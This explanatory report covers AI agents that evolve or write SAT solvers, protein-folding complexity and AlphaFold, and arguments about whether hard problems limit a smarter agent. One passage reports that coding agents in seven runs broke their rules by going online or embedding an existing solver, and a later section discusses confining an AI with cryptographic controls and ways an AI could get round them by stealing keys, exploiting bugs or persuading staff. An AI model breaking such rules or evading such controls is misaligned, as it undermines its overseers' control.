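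The results depend on which solver they are compared with. In *AutoSAT*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 19 collections of formulas. It beat both the older solver MiniSat and tuned versions of it on 12 collections, but beat both Kissat and tuned versions of it on only four. AutoModSAT divides the solver into modules so that the model can work on a larger program than it could process at once. Its developers report better results than Kissat and CaDiCaL on several collections.

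In September 2025 a team mostly from NVIDIA let AI agents change an entire solver. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe the system, SATLUTION, which began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. It improves them in cycles:

1. A planning agent studies the code and the results so far, and proposes changes.
2. A coding agent edits the solver, which has tens of thousands of lines of code, and fixes any errors that stop it from running.
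3. Automatic tests check that the new version works and that its answers and proofs are correct.
4. The new version runs on the 2024 competition's formulas, spread over 800 processor nodes, and the results go back to the planning agent.

The agents also keep written rules for themselves, including a list of changes that failed. People had to write the first set of rules, and agents that started without any did consistently worse. Progress was fastest in the first five to ten of the 70 cycles, when the agents combined the strengths of the five original solvers. Eleven versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the correctness tests and nine were much slower than before. The automatic tests caught these versions, and the agents did not build on them.

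Yu and colleagues then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's 400 formulas. The best one solved 347, compared with 334 for that year's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, on the same machines. Yu and colleagues measured both counts themselves, since SATLUTION did not enter the competition. The winner's official count, on the organisers' computers, was 327. Codel and colleagues list 184 of the formulas as new submissions, and the other 216 came from earlier years.

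A language model helped to improve AE-Kissat-MAB, although Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as "human-designed". Its developers' description in the competition's proceedings is titled *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*, and Green and colleagues count the solver among those that language models helped to optimise. SATLUTION therefore beat another solver that a language model had helped to improve. The runner-up, Kissat-public, is a better comparison with human work. It comes from the group of Armin Biere, who created Kissat, and it solved 331 formulas in Yu and colleagues' runs. SATLUTION solved 16 more, a lead of 4 per cent of the set.

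AE-Kissat-MAB won because of its results on satisfiable formulas. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average solving time, with twice the time limit counted for every formula a solver fails to solve. On satisfiable formulas, AE-Kissat-MAB scored 716 seconds, compared with 1,397 for Kissat-public. AE-Kissat-MAB did not reach the top three on unsatisfiable formulas.

### A new solver for each family

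Green and colleagues had a coding agent running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol write specialised solvers from scratch, rather than start from an existing solver. The agent had to write one for each of the 189 families in the Global Benchmark Database, which contains 31,809 formulas from over twenty years of competitions, grouped by origin.

The agent received 80 per cent of the family's formulas and never saw the rest. It was told to work out how the formulas encoded the original problem, recover that problem from the clauses and solve it directly. Its solver did not have to use CDCL and could answer "unknown" to any formula that did not fit the expected pattern. The agent could run Kissat and CaDiCaL for comparison but could not build them into its solver.

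Each run allowed two hours of working time and ten timed tests on the visible formulas. The average run took an hour and a half and cost $37, including the computers for the tests. Green and colleagues made one run per family for each of three proof formats, or 567 in all. They barred the agents from the internet because, in trial runs, they had found it nearly impossible to keep the agents from coming across the hidden formulas in the public database. In seven runs, agents broke the rules by going online or including an existing solver, and the researchers repeated those runs.

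For each family, Green and colleagues picked the specialised solver with the best PAR-2 score on the visible formulas. The time limit was 600 seconds, so an unsolved formula counted as 1,200 seconds. They chose the best of the overall winners of the last four SAT Competitions, including AE-Kissat-MAB, in the same way, and compared the two choices on the hidden formulas. Each of the four winners was the best existing solver for between 17 and 32 per cent of the families.

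| Result on hidden formulas | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in PAR-2 score | 12-fold | 5-fold |
| Families where the specialised solver matched or beat the best winner | 64% | 64% |
| Families with at least a 100-fold improvement | 27% | 14% |

The averages are geometric means, so a tenfold gain on one family and a tenfold loss on another cancel out. An independent program checked every answer, and the second column includes the time this took for both specialised and existing solvers.

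The $37 is for one run, but the results in the table come from the best of three runs, which together cost about $111 per family. A single complete run improved the score 4.4-fold on average. The first version an agent submitted, after about 28 minutes and $11, already improved it 1.7-fold.

The specialised solvers' median score was only 1 per cent worse on hidden formulas than on visible ones, so the agents had evidently not just fitted their programs to the examples. Results for individual families are less reliable, because some families have only a handful of formulas and a single hidden one can decide the outcome.

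### What the solvers recognise

One family of formulas encodes the problem of placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each row can hold only one rook, so a board with 20 rows can't hold 21. Encoded as clauses, this problem is as hard for CDCL as the pigeonhole formulas. The specialised solver detects the chessboard structure in the clauses and determines that they require more rooks than the rows can hold. It must still write a proof that the checker can verify. VeriPB, one of the proof formats, keeps such proofs short by allowing steps that add inequalities together, as an integer-programming solver does.

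Another family encodes linear equations in whole numbers whose unknowns must be 0 or 1. The equations were turned into circuits of logic gates and then into clauses. The best specialised solver reconstructs the circuits, reads the equations off them and solves the smaller cases by a method called *meet in the middle*. For an equation with 40 unknowns, trying every setting takes about a trillion attempts. Meet in the middle instead lists the million or so possible totals for the first 20 unknowns, does the same for the other 20, and looks for a pair of totals, one from each list, that adds up to the required sum. Sorting the lists makes this search quick.

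This solver scored 137 times better than the best competition winner, or 77 times better with checking. However, the family has only six formulas, two of them hidden, and the solver can't prove that a formula has no solution. Luck also played a part, since a second run on the same family gave a 106-fold improvement without checking, while the third produced a solver that was slower than the existing ones.

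Green and colleagues had language models classify the strategies in all 567 selected solvers, which total nearly 500,000 lines of code. About 61 per cent of the solvers build a solution or a proof directly from the structure they recover. About 58 per cent use CDCL at least partly, but only 16 per cent use it alone. The recovered structures include graphs (41 per cent of the solvers), circuits (39 per cent), and constraints on how many variables may be true (28 per cent).

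Nearly all the solvers (97 per cent) first check that a formula has the structure they expect. When Green and colleagues ran the best solver for each family on all the other families, only 27 of the 189 solvers attempted more than half of those families.

The way engineers write a formula affects specialised and general solvers differently. Clauses can express "at most k of these variables are true" in many ways, and researchers have spent years developing compact encodings for CDCL solvers. Green and colleagues tried up to seven encodings on pigeonhole problems in which each hole has room for several pigeons. The plainest and longest was among the worst for existing solvers, but it led to the fastest specialised solver. Green and colleagues suspect that a plain encoding makes the original problem easier to recognise. On another problem, with formulas about a hundred times larger, one of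 the most compact encodings worked best, perhaps because the shorter formulas took less time to read.

### Where the specialised solvers failed

Existing solvers remained better on about a third of the families. The largest failure in absolute numbers was on "agile", a family of 2,597 formulas that describe circuits operating on strings of bits. The best existing solver solved 499 of the 520 hidden formulas, while the three specialised ones solved 341, 166 and 98. For another family, about packing rectangles into a strip, the agents wrote fairly ordinary CDCL solvers that first decide which rectangles overlap in which direction, and all of them were slower than the existing solver. The agents apparently found no shortcut for either family, and a CDCL solver written in two hours can't match one that people have refined for decades.

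The worst score was on "coloring-clique", where the specialised solver did about 10,000 times worse than the best winner. One of the family's 11 formulas was a shuffled copy, with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and it happened to be among those hidden from the agent, which had seen no other shuffled formula. Without that formula, the solver was 14 times better than the best winner, or twice as good with checking. The specialised solvers for many other families handled shuffled formulas, so the poor result here came from the unrepresentative sample the agent was given.

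Some of the gains reversed when the researchers included the time needed to check the solvers' proofs. On "purdom-instances", the specialised solver went from 917 times better to nearly four times worse, because it wrote proofs quickly but they took very long to check.

But checking also caught a real error in a solver for routing wires on programmable chips. The solver read each formula in blocks of 64 kilobytes, and if a minus sign fell at the end of a block, the solver dropped it and read "not-x" as "x". The error went unnoticed on the family of formulas the solver was written for, but when Green and colleagues ran it on other families, the checker rejected one of its answers.

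### Use in real programs

In software verification, a solver is usually one part of a larger program. Green and colleagues therefore collected formulas from five such programs, had agents write a solver for each program, and tested the solvers within those programs on new tasks. The table compares each solver with the method its program normally uses. A speed below 1 means the specialised solver made the program slower.

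| Program | Purpose | New tasks completed, usual method | New tasks completed, specialised solver with checking | Relative speed with checking, on tasks both completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | comparing versions of chip circuits | 16 | 8 | 2.17 |
| ORFS | comparing versions of chip circuits | 32 | 32 | 1.21 |
| CBMC | verifying C programs | 15 | 13 | 0.11 |
| Kani | verifying Rust programs | 7 | 3 | 0.59 |
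| Conda | choosing compatible software packages | 4 | 2 | 0.04 |

The results for OpenTitan and ORFS are impressive because the usual method already combines SAT solving with reasoning about circuits and does not check its answers. But the OpenTitan solver failed to recognise half of the new circuits. The specialised solver for Kani was 6.5 times better than the competition winners on hidden formulas, but it slowed down Kani itself.

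Part of the reason is that the usual methods save time by writing no proofs. But the specialised solvers were still slower in CBMC, Kani and Conda when checking was left out. CBMC and Kani can also reuse what a solver has learned from one query in the next, which the specialised solvers can't yet do. Conda normally uses libmamba, which is built on libsolv, a library with its own SAT algorithm that people designed for the whole task of resolving package dependencies. Libmamba was about 25 times as fast as the specialised solver with checking.

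A new solver is also only worth writing if it saves more time than it takes to write. In simulations on machines with 1 to 64 processor cores, Green and colleagues counted both the time spent writing the solver and the time spent using it. When there were only a few formulas to solve, running an existing solver was usually best. When there were more than 2,000, having an agent write a specialised solver was best for most families.

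### The 2026 competition

Green and colleagues also combined over a hundred early specialised solvers into one general-purpose solver, which they write "won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition". A different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall according to SAtRes, and Green and colleagues also list it as the year's overall winner.

It is unclear which ranking their solver won. The phrase may refer to the separate ranking for satisfiable formulas, which the organisers called "SAT" in 2025. But under the 2026 rules of the SAT Competition, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete in their own sub-tracks and are ineligible for regular prizes, so the solver may have won one of those sub-tracks instead. AE-Kissat-MAB won the regular main track in 2025, but a solver like it would now presumably count as AI-tuned.

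A collection of specialised solvers has an advantage in such a competition if many of the formulas come from known families, as more than half of them probably did in 2025. An engineer with a new kind of problem would not have this advantage.

The main-track winner also recovers structure, but a more general kind. According to Anders and colleagues, its symmetry-breaking part, Satsuma, looks for variables that form a table with interchangeable rows or columns, such as the table of pigeons and holes. It also detects *Johnson symmetry*, in which the variables stand for groups of interchangeable objects, like the pairs of people in the Ramsey problem. People wrote these tests once, and the tests apply to any problem family with these symmetries.

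### Why SAT suits this method, and integer programs less so

Green and colleagues set three conditions for having agents write specialised programs:

- **Varied workloads.** The inputs must differ enough that a program for one kind can beat a program for all of them.
- **A measurable objective.** There must be a way to compare two versions, such as by their running time.
- **Checkable results.** A separate program must be able to verify each answer efficiently, so that nobody has to trust the code.

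SAT meets all three. Integer programs meet the first two, and checking that a solution satisfies the constraints is easy. Checking that it is optimal is harder, because most integer-programming solvers supply no proof.

Specialisation has long helped with integer programs. In 2010 Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown tuned the solver CPLEX to particular families of problems and made it up to about fifty times as fast. The evidence for machine-written methods is more modest. In August 2025 Milad Yazdani and colleagues described EvoCut, in which a language model proposes new cutting planes for a type of problem and an evolutionary search improves them. With these cuts, the solver had a 17 to 57 per cent smaller optimality gap after a fixed time and reached equally good solutions up to four times as fast.

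EvoCut tests whether each cut keeps the best known solutions of sample instances, but it doesn't prove that the cut is valid for every instance. In the example of the company with four projects, the cut a + b + c ≤ 2 is valid for a budget of £14 million. With £16 million, the company could afford a, b and c together and earn 25, but a solver that still used the cut would report 23 as the optimum, and its log would show nothing unusual.

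A machine-written heuristic carries no such risk if nobody needs a proof of optimality. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had written a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, a problem that can also be written as an integer program. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle, for example because a machine had run out of memory while its processors were still free. That is valuable at Google's scale, but far smaller than the hundredfold gains on some SAT families. Google was improving a rule that already worked well, whereas the SAT agents could sometimes replace an exponential search with a count.

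### New structure or known methods

Green and colleagues found that the agents efficiently implemented known algorithms from the large literature on SAT and algorithms rather than developing new ones. In most families, the structure they recovered was also already known. Whoever wrote the rook formulas knew that they were about rooks, but the translation into clauses lost this information. A human expert with enough time could presumably have written many of these solvers, but hardly anyone would have spent weeks on a single family of benchmark formulas.

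The models' training data may also have included material about some of the families, since the database is public and the models were trained on decades of papers and code about SAT. Tests on the hidden fifth of the formulas show that a solver works on new members of a family, but they don't rule out that the training data described the family.

Language models also drew on memory in a related experiment on planning. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), they evolved programs that estimate how far a state is from the goal. One program was FF, a well-known heuristic from around 2001. FF treats actions as never undoing anything, so a truck that drives to the shop is also still at the depot, and it counts the actions needed to reach the goal in this easier version of the problem. The models had started without any reference to FF, and the researchers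 concluded that they had memorised it. Letting the models reason for longer made them more likely to produce a working heuristic, but did not make the working heuristics better.

The symmetry in HAWK's lattice is a better example of new structure because experts had missed it, although the model exploited it with well-known tools. Green and colleagues' experiment was not designed to find such structure, because it rewarded agents for fast solvers on families whose origin was already known.

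## Protein structure: an NP-hard model and an easier natural problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 1998 two groups of computer scientists proved that even a very simple model of this problem is NP-hard. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. The two results are compatible because natural proteins are a small and unusual selection from all possible chains.

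### Folding on a grid

In water, most proteins fold so that their water-repelling amino acids end up together on the inside. The *HP model*, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985, includes only this effect. It treats a protein as a chain of units, each either H (hydrophobic, or water-repelling) or P (polar, or water-loving). A fold places the chain on a square grid, with each unit on its own square and consecutive units on neighbouring squares. Two H units form a *contact* if they sit on neighbouring squares but are not consecutive in the chain. The best fold is the one with the most contacts, which represents the lowest energy.

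The simplest interesting chain is HPPH, which Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* uses as its example. The chain has no contacts when stretched out straight, but bending it into a square brings its two ends together and gives it one contact, its maximum. There are 36 ways to lay out four units from a given starting square, and eight of them have this contact, all rotations or reflections of the same square.

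In the longer chain HPPHPPH, the middle H can touch both ends, which gives two contacts. The ends can never touch each other because they are six steps apart along the chain. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, consecutive units sit on opposite colours, so two units an even number of steps apart sit on the same colour and can't be neighbours.

A chain of 21 units has about 900 million layouts, and a chain of 100 units has more than 10⁴², so checking every layout is impractical for long chains. Extending the best fold of a shorter chain doesn't always work either. Kjos-Hanssen proved in *Concatenative nonmonotonicity of optimal protein folding* that adding units to a chain can lower its best possible score. This can happen when every best fold of the shorter chain encloses its end, so that the next unit has no free square.

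The yes-or-no version of the problem is whether a chain has a fold with at least K contacts. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998) that this is NP-complete on a two-dimensional grid, by a reduction from the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a three-dimensional grid, by a reduction from the problem of packing items of various sizes into boxes. In their construction, the H units can form a perfect cube exactly when the items fit.

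The chains in the proofs of these theorems encode networks and packing problems, and biologists have no reason to expect such chains in a living cell. The theorems also concern exact optima. Hart's *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* describes a fast method that always achieves at least three-eighths of the maximum number of contacts. That would be little use to a biologist, though, since a fold with three-eighths of the contacts may look nothing like the best one.

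### Levinthal's observation

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁷ years. But Fraenkel, who gave an early hardness proof for a different folding model, wrote that a protein folds within about a second. He added that it took a late-1980s mainframe about 150 hours to simulate a billionth of a second of folding. At that rate, simulating a full second would have taken 17 million years.

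Levinthal's calculation estimates how long it would take to try every candidate shape. It doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because a better method might be much faster. The million-variable chain of implications in the first section has far more candidate settings, and a laptop solves it in under a second. Levinthal concluded that proteins follow particular routes to their final shape. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that a small energy penalty for each wrong local position would be enough to reduce the folding time to a realistic length.

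Fast folding also doesn't show that nature can solve NP-hard problems. A protein chain whose most stable fold is hard to find could get stuck in a less stable one. Some natural proteins do stop short of their most stable shape. For example, the serpins, a family that includes one of the blood's main clotting inhibitors, function in a less stable shape.

### What evolution contributes

Most random chains of amino acids probably have no single stable shape. A mutation that stops a protein from folding reliably usually makes the protein useless, and organisms that carry the mutation tend to leave fewer descendants. Most surviving sequences therefore fold quickly and to one shape. This selection resembles the way the chip designer keeps revising a design until a solver can check it. Aichholzer, Bremner and colleagues proved in *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model* that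 the HP model also has chains with a single best fold, including closed chains of every even length. By contrast, no fold of HPHPHPH has any contacts, so all its folds are equally good.

Evolution also leaves evidence of a protein's shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 30 touches a negatively charged one at position 75, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 30 negative would push the two apart, but a second mutation that makes position 75 positive would repair the damage. Across versions of this protein from thousands of species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together, although they are 45 places apart in the chain. Many such pairs give a rough map of which parts touch. The map can show false contacts, because if position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching.

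The theorems about the HP model assume that the solver receives only one chain, but a biologist can also look up related proteins.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for sequences related to the target protein and lining them up position by position. A neural network then repeatedly updates two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, using each to revise the other. It also keeps the pairs consistent. For example, if position 30 is close to 75 and 75 is close to 90, then 30 can't be far from 90. The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is. The system doesn't search for the shape with the lowest energy, though it makes small adjustments at the end to lower the energy.

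The network learned to do this from measured protein structures. Scientists had determined about 170,000 of them over the previous 50 years, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. Far more sequences were available, including some from genetic material in environmental samples, which Martin Steinegger suggested adding, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

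The main test of such systems is CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Its organisers give competitors only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured or will soon measure, but have not yet published. The usual score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom.) In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures.

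### The position in 2025 and 2026

Later rounds brought only small gains for single proteins, because there was little room left for improvement. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, examined predictions from the 2024 round for 74 proteins or parts of proteins. At least one prediction for each had the right overall fold. Accuracy still rose with the number and variety of related sequences. Most teams built on AlphaFold 2 or its successor AlphaFold 3, and many leading teams improved their results by finding more related sequences than AlphaFold's own search does.

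Groups of proteins that bind to one another are much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30 per cent of these complexes were highly challenging, and each team predicted only about a quarter of the challenging ones correctly. Antibodies bound to their target molecules were especially difficult. The body makes new antibodies within weeks of an infection, so an antibody and the molecule it binds have not evolved together long enough to build up correlated mutations. According to CASP (2026), the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau". CASP also reports that deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting the shapes of RNA and DNA, and that both failed badly when no related structure was available.

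A team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. Mao and Yang (2026) explain in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system extends the evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidates. Their article gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

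General-purpose language models remain far behind specialised systems at predicting protein structure. In November 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models on protein problems, allowing them only reasoning and basic coding tools. Head Topics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives their average TM-scores, which measure how well a predicted shape matches the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated proteins typically score a little under 0.2, and a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 0.26 and an unreleased research model 0.38, while the specialised system ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

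The same models did much better at designing new proteins. GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialised programs chose the amino acids and selected candidates. Of the 322 proteins the researchers made, 35 attached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of the tasks tested, but calls the prediction of complete structures a clear weakness. Design is easier in one respect, because the designer chooses the instance. The 35 successful designs may be enough even though 287 failed, but someone who needs the structure of a particular virus protein can't swap it for an easier one.

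### Learned physics or recall

AlphaFold might have learned how physical forces shape a protein, or it might rely mostly on resemblances to structures in its training data. Several tests of this have given conflicting evidence.

In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence without any related sequences, together with candidate structures of varying quality. The network's confidence estimates ranked the candidates well. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, and that it needs the related sequences mainly to find roughly where to search. Yuan and colleagues also cite findings that AlphaFold predicts a small fraction of natural proteins accurately from the sequence alone.

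Other tests changed the protein and checked whether the prediction changed too. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the sites where small molecules attach to proteins, so that the molecules should no longer fit. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put them in the same place anyway. One CASP16 target was a piece of a bird virus's protein, cut at points where the virus doesn't cut it. Most predictions gave the piece an extended helix at its end, but in the measured structure the end folds back against the rest. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut changed the shape and that the programs were insensitive to it.

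Proteins that switch between two shapes are another useful test, because a program that modelled the physics correctly should find both. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues reported in 2024 that versions of AlphaFold found the switch in 35 per cent of such proteins that were probably in the training data, but in only one of seven that were not. Seven proteins are too few to conclude much from the difference between these rates. Stronger evidence is that AlphaFold's confidence estimates did not distinguish low-energy shapes from high-energy ones.

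AlphaFold has therefore probably learned enough physics to judge a shape that is nearly right, but not enough to work out what happens to a sequence unlike those that evolution has produced. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* likewise advises scientists with a truly novel protein to be cautious, because the success on single proteins is mainly for those that at least distantly resemble known structures.

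Recall is even harder to distinguish from understanding in language models, because OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used in training. In another OpenAI experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for small proteins whose structures had not been published. Of the 123 that attached to their targets, 38 shared only 30 to 50 per cent of their amino acids with the original. OpenAI argues that memory alone can't explain this, but some scientists suspect that part of the results reproduces training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

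### What AlphaFold did not solve

No known fast method finds the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain, either in the HP model or with realistic forces. AlphaFold 2 isn't such a method, because it predicts a shape without proving anything about its energy. It also predicts only the final folded shape, so it doesn't explain the folding pathways that Levinthal had in mind.

Many proteins, or long stretches of them, have no fixed shape, so a single structure can't describe them. In CASP16, for example, many programs predicted a helix where experiments had shown a flexible loop, though Yuan and colleagues think the helix might be a real alternative shape. The CASP organisers now treat predicting collections of shapes as a major area for expansion. Proteins with few known relatives also remain difficult. Many of these come from viruses, which evolve quickly.

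### Ramez Naam's example

In early 2014, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam cited protein folding to argue that AI would not improve itself explosively. Gwern quotes him in *Complexity no Bar to AI* as writing that "even some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". Naam listed folding alongside the travelling salesman problem and simulating quantum systems, and thought that raising an AI's intelligence might be exponentially difficult too.

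AlphaFold has not refuted Naam's statement about folding, which covers only "some" scenarios. Arbitrary chains may well be among them, although the 1998 theorems show only that the problem is NP-hard, not that solving it must take exponential time. The natural inference that folding would stay out of reach until computers became exponentially more powerful was wrong. Less than seven years after Naam wrote, a program could predict the structures of most single natural proteins in minutes or hours by using information that the hard version of the problem leaves out.

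It is less clear how much we can infer from this about the value of greater intelligence. AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of rivals who could use the same public structures and sequences, so a better method made a large difference. But laboratories had taken half a century to measure those structures, and no program could have learned from them before then. Folding was also only an analogy in Naam's argument. AlphaFold's success shows that the analogy was a poor one for natural proteins, but it does not show whether designing a more intelligent AI is more like folding a natural protein or an arbitrary chain.

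## Whether shared limits cancel a smarter agent's advantage

Naam's comparison with protein folding was part of a broader argument. People and machines face the same intractable problems, so even a very intelligent machine would soon meet obstacles that intelligence can't remove. The argument has four steps:

1. The tasks that give an agent power, such as planning, design and research, contain NP-hard problems.
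2. No agent can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.
3. A smarter agent can therefore handle only slightly larger instances than people can.
4. Its advantage over people is therefore slight.

Gwern, who sets out a longer version, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers the premises questionable or false.

### Three versions of the argument

Naam was arguing against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself by designing a better AI, which would design a still better one. He used a model from a reader, Paul Baumbart, that defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and starts with designers of intelligence 1 who can build an AI of intelligence 2. The model assumes that building an AI twice as intelligent is four times as hard, and that a designer's output is proportional to its intelligence. The AI of intelligence 2 can do twice the work of the original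 designers, which is enough to build an AI of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.8. The next two AIs reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and none ever gets past 4. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out runaway improvement.

Gwern objects that this model holds computing power fixed. If each generation also has twice as many computers as the one before, and output grows in proportion, the same assumptions give intelligence levels of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as multiples of the designers' level. Gwern adds that intelligence can matter without growing forever, as long as it levels off well above the human level. With fixed computing power, the model levels off at four times the designers' level if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and at about 3.1 times if difficulty grows like e to the power of intelligence. These numbers only illustrate the model, since nobody knows how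 hard it is to design a more intelligent AI. Growth with the square is polynomial, so that version of the argument doesn't depend on NP-hardness.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on such problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replies that chess and Go, which Myhrvold named among AI's most impressive successes, are hard in the same sense. Myhrvold's argument also works only if the theorems don't apply to people. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would probably limit human brains just as much as computers, so it has no bearing on the differences between them. Aaronson wrote that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones evolution gave us, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in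 polynomial time.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, accepts that the limits are shared and finds this reassuring. He argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness results apply to every possible program. He expects natural problems to constrain a superintelligent AI much as they constrain people.

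### Hard problems and the instances an agent meets

Adams illustrates hardness with the travelling salesman problem, SAT and the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. All three are NP-hard, but people regularly solve large instances of them. The company that had to choose projects within a budget faced a small knapsack problem. With 1,000 projects and a budget of a million pounds, a program can keep a table of the most the company could earn by spending up to each whole number of pounds, updating it one project at a time. This takes about a billion simple steps. The method becomes impractical only when the budget has many more digits.

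Planning problems can be much larger than this and still require almost no search. Gwern cites a planner built by Jussi Rintanen that translated a satellite-scheduling problem with 989,250 possible actions into a formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The planner found a plan without backtracking in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. This was a benchmark problem, and Rintanen called it an extreme case.

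An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what people or AIs can do, because they can exploit a regularity in the instance, accept an approximate answer, or avoid having to solve the problem.

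Some small instances are hard for every known method. Finding the best assignment of 30 hospital departments to 30 rooms took years of processor time, though a hospital could have used a slightly worse layout. To show that shared limits cancel a smarter agent's advantage, someone would have to name a task that confers power, then show that the instances an agent would meet are hard and that an approximate answer wouldn't be good enough. Cryptography comes closest to meeting these conditions, since a nearly correct key is usually useless.

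### Confining an AI with hard problems

Adams argues that people who want to put obstacles around an AI should build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. For example, a factory robot could obey only commands that carry a valid digital signature. An AI without the signing key couldn't forge a signature, however intelligent it was, as long as the signature scheme was secure.

But a scheme can have an undiscovered weakness, as HAWK did. Established schemes have a better record. The natural obstacles that Adams expects an AI to face are less reliable, since nobody chose them for being hard.

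An AI could also bypass the mathematics by stealing the key, exploiting a bug in the robot's software or persuading an employee to sign a harmful command. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post to implant hardware, tapping cables, stealing keys and weakening software. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

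Signatures and encryption would still be worth using, since they block some routes completely if the cryptography holds. But they protect only the actions that somebody thought to secure with them, and a useful AI needs permission to do many things. Adams says he has no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety.

### What extra computing power and better methods buy

The claim that a smarter agent can handle only slightly larger instances is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose an agent can carry out 10¹⁸ steps, or about 12 days' work for a thousand processors that each do a billion steps a second. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. For 3-SAT, theorists have proved that randomised algorithms can reduce the growth rate to about 1.307ⁿ, at least for formulas with a single solution. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 eventually grows more slowly, but only at impossibly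 large sizes. The table also includes a hypothetical method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps and a method that takes n³ steps, like Gaussian elimination for XORSAT.

| Steps needed for n variables | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | about 60 | about 70 |
| 1.307ⁿ | about 155 | about 181 |
| 1.1ⁿ | about 435 | about 507 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

If the smarter agent only has more computing power, the claim is right. A thousand times as many steps raise the limit for the 1.307ⁿ method from 155 variables to 181, an increase of about a sixth. A person who carried out one step a second nonstop for 30 years would complete about a billion steps, enough for 77 variables. A machine that carried out a billion times as many steps could handle only twice as many variables.

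A better method makes far more difference. Lowering the base from 1.307 to 1.1 nearly triples the number of variables the method can handle, from 155 to 435. With the 1.307ⁿ method, 435 variables would take over 10⁵⁰ steps, more than any computer could ever carry out. Nobody knows a 1.1ⁿ method that works on every 3-SAT formula, but on particular kinds of formula the number of steps can grow much more slowly. If the growth rate that Crawford and Auton measured on random formulas near the threshold continued at larger sizes, their search could handle about 1,170 variables in 10¹⁸ steps.

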